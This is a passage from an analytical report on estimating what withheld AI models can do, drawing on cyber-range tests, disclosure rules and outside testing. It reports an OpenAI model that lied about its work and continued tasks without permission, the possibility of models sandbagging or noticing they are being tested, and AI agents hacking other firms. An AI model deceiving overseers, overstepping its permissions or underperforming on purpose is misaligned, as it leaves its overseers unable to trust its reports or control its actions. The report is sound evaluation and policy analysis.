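The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also say DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data it obtained through distillation.

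The evidence of distillation comes mostly from the accused companies' American competitors and the US government, and SCSP warns that the published counts of exchanges are unverified allegations. The counts also don't closely track model ability. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba and 3.4 million to Moonshot, yet Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's best model. This is only weak evidence that distillation isn't decisive, because the counts cover different periods and leave out exchanges with other companies' models.

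Nobody outside China knows how much of the Chinese developers' progress depends on distillation. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, thinks the American lead would be about 18 months without it, instead of six to nine. Sasha Baker, who holds the same post at OpenAI, agrees that distillation helps but thinks China's talented researchers would have very capable models anyway. Both companies benefit if governments act against distillation. Benchmark scores can't show how much it contributed, as SCSP points out, because a skill gained through distillation scores the same as one the developer produced independently.

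How much a developer relies on copying American models matters most if American developers slow down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) proposes asking how large the gap would be in that case. Suppose two Chinese developers are both 7 points behind and have both been improving by 14 points a year. One makes all of its progress independently, while the other would improve by only 7 points a year without American models to copy. If American progress stopped, the first would catch up in six months and the second in a year, even though their scores today are the same.

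Distillation therefore makes a developer seem more capable of advancing on its own than it is. The resulting model is no less dangerous for having been distilled, since a model that learned to break into networks by copying another model can still break into them. The at-least rule fully applies to it.

### Whether general scores predict dangerous ones

In July 2026 the British and American government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, one of the tests that OpenAI used on Astra. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The American models took full control of the target in 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

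The American models' odds of success were thus almost seven times Kimi K3's, a much bigger difference than a general lag of about five months might suggest. The Decoder suggests distillation may be the reason. A developer that copies a public American model will see few complete attacks, because the model's safeguards block many requests for them. The institutes had switched those safeguards off for their test. CAISI cautions that Kimi K3's cyber score is less certain than the others because it rests on this one benchmark.

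Other tests made Chinese models look stronger. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that security researchers had found in June that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos in some bug-finding tasks. The headline overstates this finding, because finding flaws is a different skill from turning them into attacks, and GLM-5.2 did poorly on ExploitBench, which tests the latter.

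By September the gap in that second skill had apparently narrowed as well. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China say that an American developer tested Z.ai's newest open-weight model and found that it could build complete attacks by itself at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity, but a five-month gap is close to that and about what one would have predicted from the general scores. The change was that anyone could now download a model with this ability.

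Longer attacks remained harder. The security company Irregular tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage cyberattacks, and the model completed three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it was still behind the leading models.

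General scores correctly predicted which of the two Chinese models would do better on ExploitBench, but they gave little idea of how far either would trail the American models. A government worried about a particular danger has to test for it directly, and has to separate what a model can do from what its safeguards allow. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but a model that answers more of these questions doesn't necessarily answer them better.

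### Experts who forecast the past

Experts can misjudge dangerous capabilities even when the models are publicly available. In a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity when AI would match a team of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but testing showed that an existing model already matched the team.

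The typical expert had put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached this result. AI already had, so by their own reasoning the risk was five times what they thought. They may have given the test too much weight, since it doesn't measure hands-on laboratory skill. But they were wrong about whether AI had reached the result, which anyone with access to the models and the test could have checked. It is worth testing whether today's models already have a capability before asking experts when it will arrive.

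## What is known of models that developers withhold

The experts in that study could have checked their forecasts by testing a model that was already public. Outsiders can test a withheld model only if the developer lets them. Otherwise, they depend on what the developer publishes, what leaks, and what they can infer from the developer's behaviour.

### How long developers have held models back

Only one recent case has a public date for every stage from internal use to release. In the *system card* (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says its staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026, after 24 hours of checks that the model would not damage the company's systems. Anthropic had not run such checks before internal use of any earlier model. The public learned of the model on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left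 in an unsecured data store. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 9 June it released a slightly stronger successor, Mythos 5, along with Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use.

Anthropic's staff had Mythos 30 days before the public heard of it, 42 days before Anthropic announced it and 105 days before ordinary customers could use a comparable model.

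OpenAI has published fewer dates. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If that model is at least as capable, the cancellation delayed public access to GPT-6.1's abilities by only a few weeks.

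*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that both companies had models far more powerful than anything they had released. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, and the companies don't dispute the claim in their quoted replies. This is the largest reported gap but also the vaguest, because the article gives no test scores and nobody can convert "far more powerful" into a number of months. The article does offer a rough upper limit, since even these models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

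| Model | First internal use | How the public learned of it | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | Leak, 26 March | Selected partners, 7 April |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not published | OpenAI's own statements, August | 3 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not published | Press report and OpenAI's confirmation, 28 September | Cancelled |
| Stronger Anthropic and OpenAI models | Not published | Sources who spoke to Axios, 24 November | Not released |

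Long delays go back at least to GPT-4. OpenAI said it spent six months on safety work and refinement before releasing the model in March 2023 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Models improve faster now, so a six-week delay can hide more progress than it used to. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* similarly argues that company insiders' two months of extra information would be worth far more if progress sped up.

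These cases are probably not typical, because each became public through an announcement, a mistake or worried employees. If a developer quietly used a model for half a year and then replaced it, outsiders might never know.

Developers may also start to withhold more models. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced coding and research systems for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about what companies would do with a model able to speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep it internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The most common reason given for secrecy was that a public model would help competitors, and for release, that developers need revenue and investors. Of the 182 people invited,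 25 agreed to take part, so the proportions are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

One participant expected developers to keep their largest models private and sell cheaper ones distilled from them, because the large ones cost too much to serve and rivals might copy them. In that case, the gap between the withheld models and those on sale would be permanent, and testing the products would always underestimate what the developer's best models can do.

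### What the evidence on Mythos supported

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws, but few people could check this claim. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a critic who suspected the claims were "overhyped" and complained that Anthropic was praising a model others could not evaluate.

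Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) assesses the two skills separately. To measure exploitation, it combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index, using a version of the method behind Epoch's general index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

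A delay in days is therefore a poor measure of what a developer is withholding. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the general index, 42 days of ordinary progress adds only 1.6 points. But if the best public model had been exactly on the hacking trend when Anthropic announced Mythos, anyone judging Anthropic by that model would have underestimated its exploitation ability by about seven months of progress, even though its staff had been using Mythos for only six weeks.

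Mythos clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on newer and harder tests, though some people had concluded that it was no better. Epoch AI found two reasons for the confusion. Some testers had used an early version that was close to GPT-5.5 and much weaker than the one partners received in April, and several of the first comparisons relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

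The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. The increase may have come from Mythos being better at finding flaws, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security startup AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos. In curl, heavily checked data-transfer software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos and earlier models were all very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage lay more in judging which flaws were serious and raising fewer false alarms.

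Outsiders had confirmed half of Anthropic's claim about two months after the announcement, but the other half remained unresolved. They could not have confirmed even that much in March, when they had only a leaked draft and a few words from a spokesperson.

### What company statements are worth

A *signal* is an observable fact that makes one belief about a developer more likely than another. A company's statement is a strong signal only if the company would probably not have made it if it were false. Developers have commercial reasons to exaggerate their models' capabilities and regulatory reasons to understate them. They may also keep quiet to avoid prompting rivals to move faster.

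In response to the leak, Anthropic called the new model "a step change" and the most capable it had built. It also described the exposed files as early drafts that did not involve its core systems, according to a second article by Fortune (2026). These statements don't conflict, because one concerns the model and the other the breach. But the company had an interest in making both, and neither contained anything an outsider could test.

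A company's decision to withhold a model is also ambiguous. Anthropic says in the system card that it limited access because of the model's hacking ability. The Decoder quotes another reason from the leaked drafts, that the model was "very expensive for us to serve", and reports that Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. Both reasons may be genuine. Outsiders also could not have predicted the decision from Anthropic's published safety policy, because the company says the policy did not require it.

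A company's statements deserve more trust when they go against its interests. OpenAI gave up a planned product when it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, and it had little to gain by falsely admitting that the model was deceptive. Its claim that the model was more capable than its predecessors did it no harm and may have reassured investors. An analyst can reasonably trust the admission more than the capability claim, although both were part of the same news.

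A company's honest assessment can also be wrong. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Mythos had improved faster than the previous trend, and the company attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research. Outsiders cannot check that explanation. Anthropic also said that late in its testing it had found oversights that could have made it underestimate its models. Mythos had done so well on many objective tests that the company had to rely more on trends and its staff's impressions.

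### Results, accidents and computing power

Some evidence about withheld models doesn't depend on trusting the developer, because mathematicians can check a proof themselves. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. These results set a minimum for what the companies' internal models can do with expert help.

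The minimum applies only to mathematics, however, and outsiders can't tell from a proof how many attempts failed, how much computing power the work took or how much the mathematician contributed. The developer also decides what to publish, and a company that will publish a famous proof to look capable has good reason to withhold a new method of attacking power grids. Outsiders will therefore tend to learn more from published results about harmless abilities than about dangerous ones.

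Accidents can provide less selective evidence than developers' own disclosures. Mills attributes the break-in at Hugging Face to unreleased models, which would mean that Hugging Face had direct evidence of what those models could do. A break-in shows what a model did against one real target, and the victim can investigate it independently. But outsiders can't rely on accidents for evidence, since a careful developer may have a very capable model and no accidents.

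If a developer shifts chips from customers to internal work, that could be an early sign that it has a model it finds more valuable to use than to sell. One researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. Even a very large shift could be invisible from above, because the buildings would look the same. If OpenAI had moved a tenth of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents from customers to research at the end of 2025, researchers would have gained 174,000, enough for a 100-day training run of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

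Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that shifts in both chips and staff towards internal use can show how fast a company is automating its research. Outsiders mostly see indirect traces, such as tighter limits on customers' use or a change in job advertisements, and these have other explanations. A developer whose models do much of the engineering may hire fewer engineers, but so may one that is short of money. Even a confirmed shift of chips need not mean faster progress, because safety work uses them too. For example, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored.

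### When silence is a signal

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. In early 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals for reactions to the discovery. He found none, and noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that they were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

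Flyorov was right, and he reached his conclusion from public material alone. Soviet spies had also been sending reports on British bomb research since 1941. His inference was easier because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics and the people who stopped publishing were its leading specialists. They had no product to protect, which left few innocent explanations for their silence, although war work on subjects such as radar could account for some of the missing papers.

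Suppose an analyst thinks a secret project is 30 percent likely. If there is one, the specialists stop publishing 90 percent of the time, and if there isn't, they stop only 5 percent of the time. After they fall silent, the probability of a secret project is

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 89 percent.

AI companies often keep their methods secret for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI left the model's size and training method out of its GPT-4 technical report, citing competition as one reason. If a company with no breakthrough would also be silent 80 percent of the time, the same calculation gives a 33 percent chance that a silent company has one, barely more than the analyst's starting estimate.

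Even in Flyorov's case, the absence of published papers did not show when the weapons project began. American physicists started withholding fission papers in 1940 to keep them from Germany, well before their government committed to building a bomb. Someone who inferred a full weapons project from the silence that summer would have been too early.

A developer's silence is more useful as evidence when it covers one subject and departs from usual practice. If a developer has published hacking scores for every earlier model and omits them for a new one, while reporting everything else as usual, general commercial secrecy doesn't explain the omission well. The same is true if specialists at several rival companies stop publishing on one subject at about the same time, since they are less likely to share a commercial reason. Looking for such gaps may also work better with universities and state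 institutes, where researchers normally publish to advance their careers. Even then, an analyst learns only that someone thinks the subject is worth hiding, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

### Leaks and whistleblowers

The Mythos leak came from a misconfigured data store and gave the public 12 days' notice of the announcement. The Axios article relied on people who chose to talk. It had two dozen sources, so it was probably not invented, but many of them may have heard the same things from the same colleagues, and people who fear a model are more likely to call a journalist than people who find it disappointing. The sources' accounts are therefore better evidence that powerful internal models exist than of how powerful those models are.

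*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happens to people who report wrongdoing, using a random sample from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, mostly as executives or mid-level staff.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
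|---|---|
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Unjustly lost their job | 20–30% |
| Damaged their career | 43–57% |
| Made their first report to someone outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report to someone outside | At least 83% |

The ranges reflect cases where the facts were unclear. In a sample of 30, chance could also easily move the retaliation figure by 17 percentage points either way. The low figure for anonymity is probably misleading, since people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous. Two of the four who sought anonymity later lost it. The sample also leaves out everyone who saw something wrong and kept quiet, and those whose reports failed, so it can't show how often insiders speak up.

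The change in recipients matters most for learning about a withheld model. Half of these people first told someone inside their organisation, so outsiders often heard only after a manager had failed to act. At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, quick compared with the Soviet defectors but slow for AI. Anthropic announced Mythos 42 days after its staff began using it. An employee who spent six months raising concerns internally would be describing a model that customers already had.

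An employee who knows of a powerful unreleased model may have no wrongdoing to report, because having one is not in itself illegal. Most of the 30 cases involved fraud, safety violations or other wrongdoing. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower office for AI should advise employees who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. They also recommend anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation and a share of any fine. The comparable programme at the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10 to 30 percent, and they think an AI programme may need to pay more because AI employees give up such well-paid careers. The office would also need enough staff. The commission received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and had 30 to 50 people to sort them, or at least 500 tips per person.

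### What developers have to disclose

Some laws already cover internal use. According to Charnock and colleagues, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and to send the state a summary of these assessments every quarter. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act has similar provisions for internal use, with confidential quarterly summaries. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers are asked to describe how they have used a model, including to build or test other models.

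Neither the California law nor the EU code specifies which facts about internal models a company should disclose or make public. A developer could describe its procedures at length without saying that it has a model well ahead of its products. Because the quarterly summaries are confidential, state officials could know about such a model while the public and other governments did not.

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions for companies to answer about any model that does important internal work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can also use it.

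| Category | Examples of what a company would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on tests of programming and AI research; the share of internal use that goes to internal models; any large lead in areas such as hacking |
| Usage | What the models do; how long they work without human direction; how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
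| Safety measures | How the company monitors and restricts the models; how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards |
| Governance | Which uses it forbids; roughly how many employees have access; how it responds to worrying behaviour |

Companies would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. The first condition matters more, because with reports only every 90 days, the whole period from Mythos Preview's first use to its announcement could have fallen between two reports, as could the period from OpenAI's first warning to Astra's release. But each company would decide which changes count as significant, and Charnock and colleagues admit that frequent changes might lead companies to rush their reports.

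Charnock and colleagues concede that public reporting has other drawbacks. Details about chips and model families could reveal a company's research plans, including a new training run long before the model's release. News that one developer had moved many chips to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. A description of safeguards could help someone get around them. Companies might also examine their own practices less closely if they had to publish what they found. To address most of these problems, Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. They did not estimate how much staff time the reporting would take.

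Developers volunteer some information about models they withhold. Anthropic has said that its staff became about four times as productive on average with Mythos Preview, and that they used the model widely in the later stages of its development. These statements are more informative than a general promise of safety, but the productivity figure doesn't mean research went four times as fast, because experiments also need chips and time to run.

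Charnock and colleagues pick out four questions for companies unwilling to answer everything, choosing those they think combine large benefits with little burden. Only one, a broad question about how internal models differ from public ones, concerns what the models can do. A company could answer it with a phrase as vague as "a step change". Test scores and the share of use that goes to internal models would help outsiders more, but the four questions don't cover them.

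The proposal's main weakness is that outsiders can't easily verify the reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. That deterrent works only if the truth eventually comes out. A company that understated a model's abilities and then scrapped the model would run little risk of being caught unless an employee spoke up or an independent auditor had examined it.

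## What testers and auditors inside a developer can establish

An outsider who can test a withheld model doesn't have to rely on the developer's claims about what the model can do. How much they learn depends on what the developer lets them see and for how long.

### What each kind of access allows

In their paper on outside testing, Charnock and colleagues separate access to the model, information about it and time to study it. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, which build on black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The table adds an ordinary customer for comparison:

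| Access | What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The product, with its safeguards and usage limits | The model can do at least what it did; a refusal or failure means little |
| AL1 | A version without safeguards, its written reasoning, a summary of the company's own tests | Whether the model was unable to do something or only unwilling; obvious dangers |
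| AL2 | Extra training on the tester's own data, the probabilities behind each answer, a description of how the company tested | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do |
| AL3 | All the model's internal workings, full internal reports, details of the training data | The most accurate estimate available, and whether the company's claims match its records |

Having AL1 access rather than a customer's access matters a great deal for judging a model's hacking ability. When OpenAI tried to trick its models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. A customer who made the same requests would have got help from Astra about a fifth as often as from Sol, and might have concluded that Astra, the newer model, was worse at hacking.

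At AL2, testers can measure rare behaviour without waiting for it to happen. If a model gives a certain short answer once in 1,000 tries, a tester who can only ask questions needs about 3,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the model's probabilities needs far fewer.

AL3 was still mostly theoretical in January 2026. Researchers had used such methods on open-weight models, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside tester who had tried them on a closed one. They thought leading companies could already offer AL2 without much risk.

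All three levels assume at least 20 working days. The European Union's code of practice treats that as appropriate for most tests, but outside testers have often had far less. In three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. But if testing takes longer, the developer may change the model before the testers finish.

Even complete access to one model doesn't reveal whether the developer has a stronger one. To find out, an auditor needs records of training runs and internal use, and probably conversations with staff, who may know which tests the company abandoned. The three levels cover documents but not interviews.

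### Two simulated company networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to take over by itself. Its range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

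AISI had made this network easy to attack by leaving a way in, having nobody defend it, and not penalizing the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended ones.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. It follows many standard security practices and has no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had beaten it without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

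| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is very probably above 78 percent. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical for cyber. Both models did original security research during the test, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

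*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises AISI's many caveats about this result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI responded to its alarms. One Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was also smaller than most real ones and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search.

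A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The test is therefore better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of whether they can break into one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version. The test didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

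### What the public could have concluded at each date

| Date in 2026 | New public evidence | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones | At least one withheld model can take over a weakly defended network |
| May | A newer Mythos also beats a simulated industrial control system | April's failure on that system no longer describes Anthropic's best model |
| August | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical | A model able to attack hardened targets may exist |
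| September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical; Irregular publishes its own tests | Astra is a much better hacker than Sol |
| December | Both Astra models beat Zero Energy | A government tester has confirmed that they can take over a hardened network, at least from a foothold |

In April, nobody outside the companies could have known how soon a model would beat a well-defended network. AISI's testers had good access to current models but still weren't good at predicting the next ones. The institute expected Zero Energy to last much longer than it did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), it repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year.

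OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but AISI's result on Astra only became public eight months after that announcement. The delay did little harm in this case because OpenAI had declared the model Critical 91 days before AISI reported. If OpenAI had understated the model's ability, outsiders would have depended much more on AISI.

They would also have had the tests by Irregular, the security company that later tested GLM-5.3. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware:

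| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

This was good public evidence of a large improvement, and it came about three months before AISI's report. But anyone who took Astra's zero on the hardest tasks as the limit of its ability could easily have expected it to fail on Zero Energy too.

### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

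Even testers with special access can establish only the minimum a model can do. A pass shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may come from the model, the test or bad luck.

Testers who run only a few attempts can miss a capability by chance. Mythos finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If AISI had run only three of those ten, chosen at random, it would have had a 29 percent chance of seeing no success. An attacker whose model succeeds 30 percent of the time can keep trying, and ten tries would give a 97 percent chance of at least one success.

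Testers may also put too little effort into elicitation. AISI let Mythos use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its results were still improving at that limit. AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have beaten Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions. McFadyen and colleagues point out that even a result that has stopped improving can mislead, because a time limit or a cap on steps may have stopped it. They recommend reporting how ability rises with computing power instead of one score. The high end of such a curve suggests what a rich state could do with the model, and the low end what a criminal could do cheaply.

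How much capability testers can elicit also depends on how long they have. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days, from 10 to 13 November. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would have taken nearly half that time. A model that needed a week to break in would have failed the test, even though a real attacker could have let it run that long.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in tests, but the research group Apollo raised the possibility that it might have noticed the tests rather than been honest. A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, though it can't fake a success on a test that requires it to take over a network. Charnock and colleagues think access to a model's internals may help to expose sandbagging. Extra training can also help, since a model that suddenly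 succeeds after a little training probably had most of the skill already.

Some tests measure the wrong thing. Mythos failed AISI's industrial control range in April, but it got stuck in the part of the range that resembled an ordinary office network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version beat the range in three of ten attempts the following month. AISI's April result may have been correct for the version it tested, but anyone who still relied on it in June to judge Anthropic would have been wrong.

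A test can also be too easy to show differences between the best models. Zero Energy can barely distinguish them any longer, though the two Astra models still differ in its time and cost figures.

Finally, results often arrive after the developer has started using the model. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for six weeks when the company announced it and AISI published its results. GPT-6.2 Astra's test ended four days before its release. Even a reliable pass at that stage would have shown only that the model was safe enough to sell, and would not have covered what it might already have done inside the company.

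A pass is also limited evidence, because testers can make a task easier by accident, as happened with Zero Energy's setup error. But they can find such mistakes by studying what the model did, whereas the record of a failed attempt may not show the method that would have worked.

### Who may look inside, and on what terms

Most outside testing has depended on developers agreeing to it. This began to change in Europe on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

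The code of practice asks companies that sign it to give outside testers "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word precisely. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least AL1 access, including access to the model's written reasoning and to versions with the fewest safeguards, but they acknowledge that others could read it differently.

The first serious dispute over the Commission's powers concerns tests inside companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked other firms. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by early December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations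 that month. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have full powers over products but few over withheld models, which outsiders know least about.

In the United States, Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check the companies against. An audit of controls can establish that a company follows its own procedures for deciding who uses a model, but unlike a test such as AISI's, it does not establish what the model can do.

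Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legal duties instead. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Permanent evaluators would solve several of the problems above because they could test a model before staff began using it, repeat tests as it changed and learn that a stronger one existed. A 60-day wait would also allow time for the 20 working days in the European code, whereas the November test lasted four days.

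None of these arrangements lets one government inspect developers in a rival country.

### Independence, secrets and large companies

A tester chosen by the developer may not be independent. A company may prefer testers who cause little trouble, and a tester who wants access to the next model has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. Testers may also have to rely on the company's account of its own work. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could have confirmed this only by seeing those results.

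One proposal is that testers should keep access to a model after its release, so that others can repeat their tests and the developer can't pick out the most flattering runs. Government testers don't need the developer's fees, but they still need its cooperation wherever no law compels it. Evaluators inside a company would have more access but could come to share its views. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk but make trade secrets harder to protect.

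Companies have good reasons to worry about giving testers access. Someone who can read a model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design. A malicious tester could use a version without safeguards to plan a real attack. Testers who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass on one company's secrets to another.

Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers, give testers temporary accounts, record what they do and show them sensitive documents in a supervised room. These measures should work fairly well against copying, but less well against knowledge passing between companies, because testers remember what they see. Confidentiality agreements help somewhat with that, but they may also stop a tester from telling the public about a danger. A sensible agreement would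 let testers publish their main findings and the terms of their access, such as AISI's disclosure that it had tested the Astra models without safeguards.

The last objection is that inspection rules protect large companies from smaller competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December. Anthropic can afford lawyers, secure rooms and staff to look after testers, but a new company may not be able to. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even leading developers may lack people with the right experience.

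Legislators can answer much of this objection by limiting the duties to the largest training runs, as California and the EU already do when deciding which models their laws cover. A company that can pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP can afford to support a few testers for 20 working days. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also fall mainly on the companies with the strongest models, giving smaller rivals time to catch up. The objection is stronger against rules that require government approval before training a model, because an established company could use that requirement to delay a newcomer.

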